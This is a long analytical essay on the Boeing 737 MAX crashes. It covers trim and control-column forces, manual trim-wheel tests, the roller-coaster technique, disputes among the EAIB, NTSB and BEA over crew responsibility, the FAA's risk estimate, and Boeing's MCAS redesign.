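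The crew of flight 302 reached the cutout switches almost six times as fast as the crew of flight 043, so they did much better by the usual measure of reaction time. But the crew of flight 043 had kept trimming while they worked out what was wrong. The crew of flight 302 cut out the motor with most of the first command still uncorrected, which left them with a much harder aircraft to fly. A target that counts only the seconds until cutout does not account for this difference.

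In a risk analysis in December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA stopped assuming that crews would reliably respond properly to an unwanted MCAS command and instead assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to do so. One of the two crews then known to have faced the failure had crashed. Neither crew had seen the FAA's directive, so the agency had some reason to expect later crews to do better, but the House committee considered the estimate far too optimistic. Even with that estimate, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect.

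## The strength needed to regain control

Five seconds after the captain of flight 302 last pressed his electric trim switch, MCAS issued its third command. The stabilizer did not move, because the crew had already used the cutout switches, and the override worked as Boeing had designed it. But over the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds, and the first officer tried to correct the trim by hand but could not turn the trim wheel.

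### What the cutout left behind

On flight 302, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units when the pilots cut off the electric trim. By the time the first officer tried the manual trim wheel, the aircraft needed about 4.8 units to fly level without force on the control column. That left roughly 2.5 units of mistrim to correct without electric trim.

During the captain's last nine seconds on the trim switch, the motor moved the stabilizer from 0.4 to 2.3 units. At that rate, about 12 more seconds on the switch would have restored the balance. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020), the same correction takes about 40 turns of the wheel by hand, because 15 turns move the stabilizer only one unit.

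The hand wheel is a workable backup when the mistrim is small, so it is very important that pilots trim before they use the cutout switches. The crew of flight 043 did this and then managed with the wheel.

### The pull on the column

With the switches in cutout, the force on flight 302's column varied between 80 and 110 pounds. The EAIB found that the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The nose moved between 7 degrees above the horizon and 2 degrees below, and the aircraft alternated between climbing at up to 4,400 feet a minute and descending at up to 2,500. Overall, it climbed from 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200. The pilots still had some control through the elevators while both of them pulled.

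Part of this force came from the feel computer. Boeing calculated that the computer delivered its maximum pressure from the end of the first MCAS command until the crash.

In July 2019 the Ethiopian investigators recreated the moment of the cutout in a 737 MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa, with flight 302's weight, thrust and trim. The pilot in the captain's seat pulled to climb toward 14,000 feet, and the second pilot then joined in. Together they raised the nose to between 5 and 10 degrees, but they judged the force unbearable for the time they had to hold it. Holding the column could give the crew time, but when the investigators tried to fly back and land using the elevators alone, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units and one pilot adjusting the thrust by hand, they failed.

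On flight 610 the crew never used the cutout switches, so the force on the control column kept growing as MCAS moved the stabilizer. KNKT reports that in the last 40 seconds the force on the first officer's column was 65 pounds with the stabilizer at 2.9 units, 82 pounds at 1.3 units and 93 pounds at 0.3 units.

The official reports give conflicting figures for how hard the pilots pulled in flight 302's final dive. After the crew restored power to the motor, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1 unit. As that command ended, the crew's pull fell from 100 pounds to 78 within 3.5 seconds, and the nose dropped from just above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The pilots then pulled harder, but the nose kept falling. The executive summary of the EAIB's final report gives a force of up to 110 pounds for this last pull, but the same report's history of the flight and the interim report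 both give up to 180. The lower figure matches the top of the range for the previous phase of the flight, so it may be a mistake, but the EAIB does not explain the difference.

### What a pilot can be expected to pull

Section 25.143 of the US airworthiness standards limits the force pilots may have to apply to the controls. In pitch, the limit is 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, 50 pounds with one hand, and 10 pounds for a long time. The Legal Examiner's *Lion Air accident report blames Boeing, the FAA, the flight crew* reproduces KNKT's finding that the forces on flight 610 exceeded 100 pounds, compared with the 75-pound limit. Flight 302's average of 94 pounds was a quarter above the two-handed limit and more than nine times the long-term limit.

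The first MCAS command on flight 302 lasted nine seconds. By the time it ended, the captain was already pulling back on the control column with about 90 pounds of force. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would use trim to relieve the force long before it grew that large.

The 75-pound limit may itself be too high. Its origin is unclear, but it may come from tests on young male Air Force recruits in the 1950s. *NextGen Final Report* (Beringer, 2019), a study for the FAA, measured how hard a broader group could pull. Just over 300 people, about half of them women and about half of them pilots, sat in a mock cockpit and pulled as hard as they could for three seconds. A US military standard counts any longer effort as sustained.

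| Two-handed pull on the column | Share of the sample who could not reach it for three seconds |
|---|---|
| 47 pounds (half of flight 302's average) | About a quarter |
| 75 pounds (the short-term limit) | Slightly more than half |
| 94 pounds (flight 302's average) | More than 60 percent |
| 110 pounds (the lower figure for the final pull) | Nearly three quarters |
| 180 pounds (the higher figure) | More than 90 percent |

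These shares overstate the difficulty for the two men on flight 302, because male pilots were the strongest group in the study. Two pilots pulling together could also plausibly have produced either figure for the final pull. But the people in the study had to pull for only three seconds and had nothing else to do.

Beringer also asked a smaller group to hold the long-term force for up to five minutes. Among 42 female pilots, only 60 to 70 percent could hold the pitch force for four minutes. They pushed with one hand, which is harder than pulling with two, but the force was only 10 pounds.

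### Why the trim wheel becomes hard to turn

Pilots can relieve a heavy control column by moving the stabilizer, but pulling the column makes the stabilizer harder to move. Nose-down trim raises the stabilizer's leading edge. When the pilot pulls back to keep the nose up, the elevators behind the stabilizer tilt up, and the air pressing down on them tends to tip the leading edge up further. The trim wheel moves the stabilizer through cables and a long screw in the tail, so a pilot trimming nose-up by hand has to turn the wheel hard enough to bring the leading edge down against this load.

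Higher speed increases the load because the air presses harder on both surfaces. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* points out that a nose-down aircraft also gains speed, which makes the problem worse. If the crew relaxes the column to free the wheel, the nose drops and the speed rises further.

According to Air Facts Journal's *737 MAX crashes raise questions about design, testing, certification* (2019), an earlier generation of pilots, who flew the Boeing 707 and 727, knew they could not crank a runaway stabilizer back while pulling hard on the control column and had to ease the pull first.

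### The wheel tests

The Ethiopian investigators measured the effect in two ways. In the Addis Ababa simulator, one pilot held the aircraft level at 10,000 feet while the other tried to turn the wheel two full turns nose-up. If one pilot could not move it, both tried together. The table shows their results and the number of turns needed to restore the balance. The last column is a crude estimate of the air load, calculated as the mistrim times the square of the speed and scaled so that the easiest test equals 1.

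| Speed | Stabilizer position | Mistrim | Result | Turns needed | Relative load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 knots | 4.5 units | 2.3 units | Two turns, with some difficulty | 35 | 1.0 |
| 220 knots | 3.5 units | 3.3 units | Great difficulty, less than two turns | 50 | 1.4 |
| 220 knots | 2.5 units | 4.3 units | Barely moved, less than one turn | 65 | 1.9 |
| 250 knots | 2.5 units | 3.7 units | Did not move | 56 | 2.1 |
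| 300 knots | 2.5 units | 2.8 units | Did not move | 42 | 2.3 |

The estimate ranks the five tests in the same order as the pilots' judgments. It also explains why the wheel stuck at 300 knots with less mistrim than at 220. On the same scale, flight 302, with 2.5 units of mistrim at 340 knots, comes to about 2.6. That may be too low, because the accurate airspeed, on the first officer's side, had passed 340 knots half a minute before he tried the wheel, and it later settled between 360 and 375.

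Because a training simulator might not reproduce the wheel's resistance correctly, the investigators used a Boeing test rig in Seattle in December 2019, together with representatives of Boeing, the FAA, the NTSB and the French BEA.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9.3 pounds | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 pounds | Harder, but possible with one hand |
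| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Jerky, and enough strain to affect speech |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units of mistrim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, possible but awkward with two |
| Flight 302: 340 knots, 2.5 units of mistrim | 42 to 53 pounds, by Boeing's calculation | Beyond the rig's range |

The rig could not reproduce more than 1.5 units of mistrim, so nobody in these tests felt the force the first officer faced. Boeing's calculation is still credible, because a straight line through the rig's two readings at 340 knots, with the second taken as 35 pounds, gives about 44 pounds at 2.5 units. The testers also found the wheel harder to turn at 340 knots on the rig than in the simulator, so the simulator probably made the task seem too easy at high speed.

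A strong person can push with 50 pounds of force, so the wheel on flight 302 was perhaps not immovable, but one push would have achieved very little. The testers thought 15 turns at 21 pounds would be tiring. The first officer needed about 40 turns, starting at more than twice that force. He tried for about five seconds before he reported that it was not working.

He also had to let go of the column to try turning the wheel. The rig tests suggest that he needed both hands for it, which left the captain to hold the nose up alone, and the nose fell whenever only one pilot pulled. Doing both tasks at once took more strength than the two pilots had. The captain immediately called him back to the column. About a minute later the captain said, in a straining voice, "Pitch is not enough", and the crew apparently restored power to the motor.

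### Taking the load off the tail

If the crew cannot overpower the air load, they can try to reduce it. According to Boeing's training manual for the 737, pilots might in extreme cases have to do this by speeding up or slowing down toward the speed at which the aircraft would be in trim.

This advice is hard to follow when the stabilizer is far out of trim in the nose-down direction. In the simulator tests, the stabilizer setting that balanced the aircraft fell from 6.8 units at 220 knots to 5.3 at 300, so a stabilizer at 2.3 units would be in balance only at a speed far above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. For the crew, following the manual's wording would therefore have meant flying even faster. Slowing down reduces the air load but increases the mistrim. With the stabilizer at 2.5 units, the wheel was stuck at 300 knots and barely movable at 220, but the number of turns needed rose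 from 42 to about 65. Slower flight would have helped the crew, though the wheel would still have been very hard to turn. Whether they should have reduced thrust is part of the dispute over their actions.

An older Boeing manual gave a fuller method, which pilots call the "roller coaster". A thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *The Roller Coaster technique in Boeing 737's*, quotes the instructions for a stabilizer stuck nose-down:

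1. Raise the nose well above the horizon with the elevators.
2. Slowly relax the pull on the column, which takes load off the stabilizer.
3. Turn the trim wheel nose-up while the nose drops.
4. Repeat until the aircraft is in trim.

The method works because pilots pull on the column first, then stop pulling and crank the trim wheel. Flight 302's pilots were trying to do both at once. But pilots using the method must deliberately let the nose fall, close to the ground, in an aircraft that MCAS has been pushing toward a dive. The first pull also takes a lot of force. When both pilots pulled on the column, flight 302's nose rose no more than about 7 degrees above the horizon.

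A 737 pilot in the same thread complains that later editions of the training manual left these paragraphs out, and that crews no longer practiced the technique in the simulator or heard about it in briefings. That is one pilot's account, but the experience of a US crew supports it. *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, an Aviation Week article by Broderick, describes how the crew recreated part of flight 302 in a 737 simulator. The pilot who shared the results had learned the technique only after the crashes, from pages of a 737-200 manual posted online, and his airline did not teach it. The later manual kept the principle of relieving the load but dropped the steps for doing it.

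AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* suggests that the technique might have helped both crews. That makes sense only for flight 302, because the crew of flight 610 never switched off the trim motor and had working electric trim until the end.

The US crew's session also indicates how much height the technique needs. They knew in advance what would fail and started at 10,000 feet and 250 knots, with the stabilizer at about 2 units, according to a PPRuNe thread named after the article (2019). The first officer could not move the wheel through a full turn. They then used the roller coaster several times, letting the nose drop, cranking during the descent and pulling up again. It worked, but they got as low as 2,000 feet, according to the article as quoted by Greenspun (2019) in *Boeing 737 MAX runaway trim scenario in a sim*. Greenspun concludes that they would have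 crashed if they had started with less than 8,000 feet below them.

One session by one crew cannot establish the minimum height needed, and pilots who had practiced the technique might have needed less. The simulator crew had also let the nose drop first, whereas the procedure in the old manual is to raise it first, which gains some height before the descent. But flight 302 had much less height to lose. It was 1,500 feet above the airfield at the cutout and about 3,100 feet above it half a minute before the first officer tried the wheel. It was also flying about 100 knots faster than the simulator crew at the start of their session, and every drop of the nose would have added speed. Addis Ababa's airport is 7,656 feet above sea level, so the aircraft would have been only about 6,300 feet above the runway even at the 14,000 feet the captain was trying to reach.

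## Whether the crews could have saved the aircraft

The case against the pilots is that they had real authority over MCAS and failed to use it. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. A crew could have recovered the aircraft with the controls in the cockpit.
2. The pilots knew the procedure for doing so.
3. The cockpit gave them the cues that call for the procedure.
4. A competent crew with that knowledge and those cues would have followed it.

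If all four claims are true, the crews' failure belongs among the causes of the crashes. Hardly anyone defends all four for both flights. The US and French investigators, the NTSB and the BEA, defend much of the argument for flight 302, while the Ethiopian EAIB denies that the crew could have recovered. The writer William Langewiesche made the broadest case, though he spread the blame well beyond the four pilots.

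Flight 610 was recoverable. Its electric trim worked until the end, and the captain kept control through 21 MCAS commands before handing over to the first officer. The dispute is about whether flight 302 was recoverable.

### Whether flight 302 was recoverable

The EAIB's only probable cause is the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which it calls unrecoverable. In the analysis that AeroInside reproduces, the bureau reasons that the crew could not have corrected the trim by hand. To ease the load on the tail, they would have had to release a control column that the captain could barely hold, and pilots who tried to land with the same mistrim in a simulator failed. The bureau also holds that MCAS took away the pilots' ability to trim, because it issued a new command five seconds after each correction.

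The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted the EAIB to add the crew's "inadequate use of manual electric trim and management of thrust". It argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the BEA also accepted the EAIB's account of MCAS but faulted its treatment of the crew's actions.

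| | EAIB | NTSB | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | MCAS alone | MCAS, and the crew's handling of trim and thrust | MCAS, with the crew's actions playing a role, especially before it activated |
| Control of the aircraft | MCAS made recovery impossible | Correct trim and thrust would have allowed recovery | Too little trim and too much thrust made the forces unmanageable |
| The airline | Trained both pilots by Boeing's guidelines | Failed to prepare its crews for this fault | Sent out the MCAS warnings through a system that could not show whether pilots understood them |
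| The false AOA reading | An electrical fault dating from production | A foreign object, most likely a bird | A foreign object, most likely a bird |

Specifying when the aircraft was recoverable resolves much of the disagreement. The NTSB is right that it was recoverable in the 38 seconds between the first MCAS command and the cutout. The EAIB itself writes that electric trim immediately overrides any MCAS command, and the captain's nine-second press of the trim switch cancelled the second one. Pressing it for about 12 more seconds would have balanced the aircraft. The EAIB's draft questioned whether the electric trim was working properly, but Boeing checked the possible trim failures at the bureau's request and found that none fitted the flight data.

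The EAIB is close to right about the period after the cutout. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, told the Seattle Times, in the article carried by AviationPros, that the excessive speed had by then more or less ruled out recovery. The crew later restored power to the motor, however, and a long press on the trim switch would then have held MCAS off and might have rebalanced the aircraft, but the captain pressed it twice, for a second each time.

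The reason he pressed so briefly is uncertain. Crews who recreated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim until they had relieved the force, but noted that pilots rarely hold the switch that long in ordinary flying. The EAIB thinks habit explains the captain's first, two-second press, because pilots usually trim for two or three seconds at a time. The simulator crews knew which flight they were recreating, so their instinct is weak evidence of what a surprised pilot would do.

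It is harder to say whether reducing thrust would have helped. The EAIB contends that the pull on the column, not the speed, jammed the trim wheel, because its testers found even one full turn extremely difficult at both 220 and 340 knots. Higher speed adds to the load on the tail, but slowing down with the stabilizer stuck at 2.3 units would also have increased the mistrim. Reducing thrust after the cutout therefore probably would not have freed the wheel by itself. It would have helped much more if the captain had done it earlier.

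The BEA therefore places the most emphasis on the period before MCAS acted. The stall recovery procedure, which pilots learn by heart, starts with disengaging the autopilot and the autothrottle. Under the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, the crew then sets the nose at 10 degrees up and the engine fans at 80 percent of their reference speed while the flaps are out. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on, with the fans at about 94 percent, and engaged the autopilot on his third attempt.

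The autopilot used a false minimum speed of more than 340 knots, so it lowered the nose to accelerate. It moved the stabilizer from 5.6 units to 4.6, and the aircraft began to descend at 1,400 feet a minute. The autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds, and MCAS activated soon afterwards, while the engines were still at takeoff thrust. If the crew had followed the two procedures, the aircraft would have been flying more slowly when MCAS activated, and they would have had less to correct. This is the strongest part of the case against the crew, because they could have followed the procedures without diagnosing anything about the stabilizer.

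The investigators also disagreed about what broke the sensor. The EAIB cited electrical faults that pilots had reported since December 2018 and a runway search that found no bird remains. The NTSB replied that the search took place eight days after the crash and missed the area around the taxiway where the readings diverged. The sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, found that the flight data matched earlier cases in which birds broke a vane and did not fit any internal failure. The EAIB also applied its electrical theory to flight 610, although KNKT had traced that sensor's error to a probable miscalibration at a repair shop, Xtra Aerospace. The NTSB and the BEA have the better evidence on the sensor.

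The crew would have faced the same false reading whatever damaged the vane, but the dispute over the cause affects how much to trust each agency. The EAIB answers to a government that owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the airline's parent group runs the airport where any bird hazard would have been. The NTSB represents the country where Boeing builds its aircraft. France is the home of Boeing's rival Airbus, so the BEA had no obvious motive to protect Boeing, and its agreement with the NTSB makes their shared view somewhat more credible. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation concluded that the pilots' performance had mattered even more than the design. The NTSB and the BEA do not go that far in their published comments.

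### Whether the pilots knew the procedure and saw its cues

William Langewiesche argued in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (New York Times Magazine, September 2019) that the remedy was familiar to everyone who flew the aircraft. The Independent quotes him describing the cutout switches as big, prominent and known to every 737 pilot in the world. Boeing had assumed that pilots would flip them as earlier generations had, which would have made a false MCAS command "at most a 30-second event".

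Pilots can know about a switch without having practised using it in similar conditions. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress he doubted that any US pilot had practised this malfunction before the crashes, according to Fortune's *Capt. ‘Sully’ Sullenberger Slams Boeing for Inadequate Pilot Training* (2019). His point matters because nobody in the debate calls US pilots' training weak.

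Flight 302's crew knew about the switches, because they used them. The switches were the right control, but the crew misjudged how much to trim before using them.

The critics have a stronger case on Flight 610. KNKT found that the first officer could not carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed or find the checklist in reasonable time, and that his training records showed the same weakness. Aircraft-handling difficulties seen in training also reappeared on the flight. But Lion Air bears some responsibility because it had recorded the weakness and kept him flying, and KNKT concluded that the airline's repeat training had not been effective.

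In *Letter to the Editor*, a reply to Langewiesche, Sullenberger (2019) objected that neither emergency began like a classic runaway stabilizer. The pilots first saw an ambiguous problem with airspeed and altitude, which masked MCAS. The NTSB replies that those alerts had their own procedures, so a crew could still have improved its position by following them.

That reply depends on the crew having noticed the messages. The EAIB's draft assumed that IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE never appeared on flight 302. The NTSB showed from the system's logic and from simulations that they should have. The BEA agrees, but thinks the crew most probably never saw them. In its final report, the EAIB suggests how the pilots could have missed them. A master caution light drew their eyes away from their main displays, and people notice a message best when it first appears. By the time the pilots looked back,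 the messages may already have been there, with no sound or change to attract attention. The NTSB asked the EAIB to examine the missed messages in light of the workload, experience and training in that cockpit.

### The airmanship debate

Langewiesche attributed the crews' performance to a lack of airmanship, and The Independent quotes him as calling the two accidents "a textbook failure of airmanship". By airmanship he meant a pilot's feel for the aircraft and its surroundings, including "the interplay between energy, inertia and wings". He described flight 610's first officer, Harvino, as a product of scripted flying who depended on checklists and autopilots, and he considered the captain weak in the same way. He thought such pilots were common wherever airlines were growing quickly.

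Sullenberger rejected this as an old habit of blaming pilots. He agreed that pilots must be able to master any situation and that training and experience are inadequate in many parts of the world. But he wrote that none of this excused the design of MCAS, which he called a "death trap". He had flown both accident flights several times in a full-motion MAX simulator. He didn't give the outcomes of those sessions in his letter, and he knew what was coming. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how confusing the cockpit was than of what a crew could have done.

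The two men disagree less than their exchange suggests. Langewiesche's subtitle calls the industry that puts unprepared pilots in the cockpit "just as guilty", not more so. If Boeing's confidence in the pilots was an "obsolete assumption", as he writes, then Boeing was selling aircraft worldwide on a false belief about how capable their pilots would be. His evidence of weak pilots is also evidence against the premise that an ordinary crew would have followed the procedure.

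Ask the Pilot's *Plane and Pilot*, by an airline pilot who admires Langewiesche's work, accepts his concern about the shortage of pilots but calls his article insulting to the profession. It reports that many readers came away from the article believing operator error had mattered more than the design. Flying magazine sided with Sullenberger because nobody can predict how people will react when emergencies pile up, so designers have to allow for that. Flying's reply is the more useful of the two because, although better airmanship would very likely have helped both crews, a manufacturer cannot build it into an aircraft.

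KNKT lists nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including both the aircraft's design and the pilots' actions. It defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and it lists the factors chronologically, not by importance. Five concern Boeing's work on the MAX, including its assumptions about crews, its reliance on a single sensor, the missing guidance and the disabled alert. Two concern the sensor's faulty repair and doubtful installation test, and one concerns what the crew of flight 043 left out of the log. The last is that the crew of flight 610 did not manage the alerts, the MCAS commands and the radio calls effectively. KNKT attributes this to "the difficulty of the situation" as well as to the pilots' flying, use of checklists and communication.

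The captain repeatedly trimmed against MCAS but never told the first officer that he was having to do so. When he handed over control, the first officer had been absorbed in a checklist and did not know that holding the aircraft level depended on long presses of the trim switch. A brief explanation from the captain might have saved the flight, though KNKT notes that neither Lion Air nor Indonesian regulations required him to give one.

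### One crew in three

Flight 043 is the strongest evidence that a crew could save the aircraft. Its pilots flew the same aircraft as the crew of flight 610, with the same fault, and they did not know about MCAS either. Both crews also worked for Lion Air, so a general weakness in the airline's training cannot explain why only one crew survived.

But they had the help of a third pilot in the cockpit and still took more than three and a half minutes to use the cutout switches.

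The pilots who solved the stabilizer problem also made errors of judgment that evening, which is about what one should expect of ordinary professionals under strain. KNKT considered an aircraft with a continuous stick shaker unairworthy and said the flight should not have continued to Jakarta. The captain's incomplete log entry was later one of the nine factors in the next crash.

The crew of flight 043 recovered from the failure, but an airliner's safety depends on whether crews in general would do so reliably. One success in three attempts is too small a sample to establish a rate. If the flights are treated as independent trials with the same odds, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. Conditions differed between the flights, so the real uncertainty is greater than that range suggests. Still, the interval excludes the 99 percent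 success rate that the FAA was assuming when flight 302 took off.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

After the first crash, the FAA issued its directive of November 2018 and then estimated how many fatal accidents to expect if Boeing left MCAS as it was. It used a standard calculation called the Transport Aircraft Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The analysis is dated 3 December, and FlightGlobal reported on it when Congress released the document.

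Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA predicted 15.4 more fatal crashes for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years, an average of one every three years. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Representative Peter DeFazio explained that the analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within 10 seconds.

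We can estimate from the two figures how often the FAA expected the fault to occur. If every failed response ends in a fatal crash, the number of crashes is the number of false MCAS commands multiplied by the share of crews that fail to cope. At one failure in 100, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 flights with the fault, or 34 a year. The following results keep that number fixed and change only the share of crews that fail.

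| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 |

A pilot who can override a fault 99 times out of 100 is a good safeguard on a single flight, but across a fleet the fault occurs often enough that the failures recur. To bring the expected number of crashes below one, fewer than one crew in 1,540 could fail. Nobody could demonstrate that failure rate in a simulator, because establishing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 4,600 crews in a row without a failure.

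DeFazio compared the estimate with the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. At that rate, it would take 15.4 billion flight hours to have 15.4 crashes, or about 366 years of continuous flight for each of the 4,800 aircraft. He also said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX once it had the result.

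The FAA defended itself by saying that it had issued the emergency directive within about a week of the Lion Air crash, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. This defense has some merit. The estimate of 15 crashes covered 45 years without a fix, and the FAA expected Boeing to change the software long before that. About 250 aircraft were flying at the time of the first crash. Scaling the estimate to that fleet for the four months between the directive and the second crash gives a risk of a crash of about 0.6 percent. On the FAA's assumptions, the true figure would be somewhat higher, since the fleet was growing and few aircraft fly for 45 years, but it would still look small.

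This calculation depends on the FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would have saved the aircraft. If half of all crews would have failed, the same calculation puts the chance of another crash in those four months at about one in four. The FAA had no trial of warned crews to show which failure rate was more accurate. The first crew known to have met the fault after the directive crashed, which had a probability of 1 in 100 under the FAA's assumption and 1 in 2 under the higher failure rate. One flight is not enough to establish the rate, but it favors the higher one by 50 to one. The FAA's mistake was to treat a guess about pilots as if it were as certain as the number of aircraft.

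### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for a failure can fall on the person nearest to it, even when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

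One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports led with human error, and one mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that people who looked only at them missed the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions for their mistakes.

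Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) pointed out that pilots stay legally responsible for an aircraft while software flies it. Boeing went further and relied on the pilot's response in its safety assessment. When pilots don't respond as assumed, the failure looks like their error, although an engineer put them in that position years earlier. The crews of flights 043 and 610 also knew less about MCAS than anyone else involved. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on flight 302, said the procedures were so complicated that a crew was bound to get something wrong, and that people would then blame the crew for it.

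Elish's concept fits less well in two respects. First, it describes blame that falls on someone who lacked control, and these pilots had some. Flight 302's captain could have trimmed for longer or reduced thrust, and saying so does not misplace blame if it is true. Second, the EAIB's omissions protected the airline as well as the pilots. The BEA wanted the EAIB to take the wider view that Elish asks for and explain the crew's actions through their training, their experience and the way the airline passed on information, but the EAIB left most of this out. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, accepted Boeing's responsibility but said that half the accident had not been adequately investigated.

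The pilots did not bear the legal blame either. Boeing paid the penalties and compensation in the criminal case. In a 2021 settlement with families of those who died on flight 302, it declared that it alone was liable and that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault. The Seattle Times, in an article carried by AviationPros, called that declaration a legal fiction, given what the NTSB and the BEA later published. De Luis, by contrast, worried that the agencies' comments would give secondary causes the same weight as the main one and leave the public thinking that the pilots "just didn't know what they were doing".

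## What Boeing and the regulators changed

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months and long before investigators had finished arguing about the pilots. A directive from the FAA (2020) took effect two days later. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install new flight control software, test the AOA sensors and make a check flight. Some of the changes limit what MCAS can do, while others give pilots more information or practice. The limits matter most, because they make it less likely that a pilot will need to override MCAS.

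### New limits on MCAS

An independent panel reviewed Boeing's redesign between May 2019 and October 2020. Its members came from bodies such as the FAA, NASA and the Volpe transportation research center, and none had a routine part in certifying the MAX. Their report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), describes the new logic:

1. The flight control computers compare the two AOA vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System switch off.
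2. MCAS issues one command when the AOA reading enters the high range, and it cannot issue another until the reading has left that range.
3. MCAS cannot move the stabilizer beyond a maximum that depends on the Mach number, and any trimming by the pilot during the command counts toward it. Boeing set the maximum so that the stabilizer cannot overpower the elevators.
4. When MCAS reverses its command, it returns the stabilizer to the position the pilot last chose. The old version went back to where the command had started.

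Both computers also now use the same AOA value, which is the middle of three numbers: the left vane's reading, the right vane's reading and the value they used last. If both vanes read 5 degrees and the left one jumps to 74.5, its reading on flight 302, the three numbers are 74.5, 5 and 5, so the computers keep using 5. This works less well if a vane is wrong from the start, as on flight 610, because the middle value can then lie anywhere between the two readings. The comparison in step 1 covers that case.

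On flight 610 the vanes' readings differed by about 21 degrees, nearly four times the new threshold, so the new software would have kept MCAS off for the whole flight. The crew would still have had a stick shaker and conflicting speeds and altitudes, which KNKT thought were manageable until MCAS activated. If the comparison had failed, the captain would have had to trim out a single movement of at most 2.5 degrees, instead of the more than twenty MCAS commands he faced.

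The vanes on flight 302 diverged more than a minute before the first MCAS command, so the comparison would have prevented that command too. The one-command rule alone might also have been enough. Without the second command, the captain's nine-second press on the trim switch would have moved the stabilizer from 2.3 to about 4.2 units, and two more seconds would have returned it to 4.6, where it was before MCAS first moved it. The crew would not have needed the cutout switches or the trim wheel.

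The new comparison reduces the risk across the fleet by more than any plausible improvement in training could have. The FAA's estimate of 15.4 further crashes implied about 1,540 flights with a false MCAS command over the life of the fleet. If the comparison missed one such fault in 1,000, a rate chosen purely for illustration, only about 1.5 of those flights would depend on the crew. Even if half of all crews failed, fewer than one crash would be expected, compared with 770 under the old design.

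Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* remarks on how little Boeing had to change to make a false activation harmless. But the redesign makes MCAS easier to lose, because a fault in either vane now switches it off. That is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without MCAS, as paragraph (c) of the stability augmentation rule requires. Boeing flew tests in mid-2020 with the Speed Trim System inoperative and submitted a separate compliance report on that paragraph.

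Comparing two vanes also can't catch an error that both share, or one too small to reach the threshold. The board's simulator sessions included a disagreement of 5.4 degrees, just below the threshold, and the board found the design safe and compliant.

The review also found a fault unrelated to the vanes. In simulator tests, two very unlikely failures inside a flight control computer moved the stabilizer nose-down, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing found the result unacceptable. Boeing reclassified these failures as catastrophic and made the two flight control computers check each other. In 2012, after a test pilot was slow to respond to a stabilizer runaway, Boeing had instead graded such a runaway as "hazardous", on condition that crews were trained.

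### What pilots now see and practice

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, whether or not the airline bought the optional gauge. The board noticed that the alert was still missing from the head-up display, a transparent screen from another supplier that sits in front of the captain, and asked for it to be added.

Boeing rewrote several checklists. The runaway stabilizer checklist now warns that the trim wheel may be hard to turn and may need both pilots, a warning it lacked when flight 302 crashed. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light and its checklist now also cover the loss of MCAS, which the pilots' manuals once left out.

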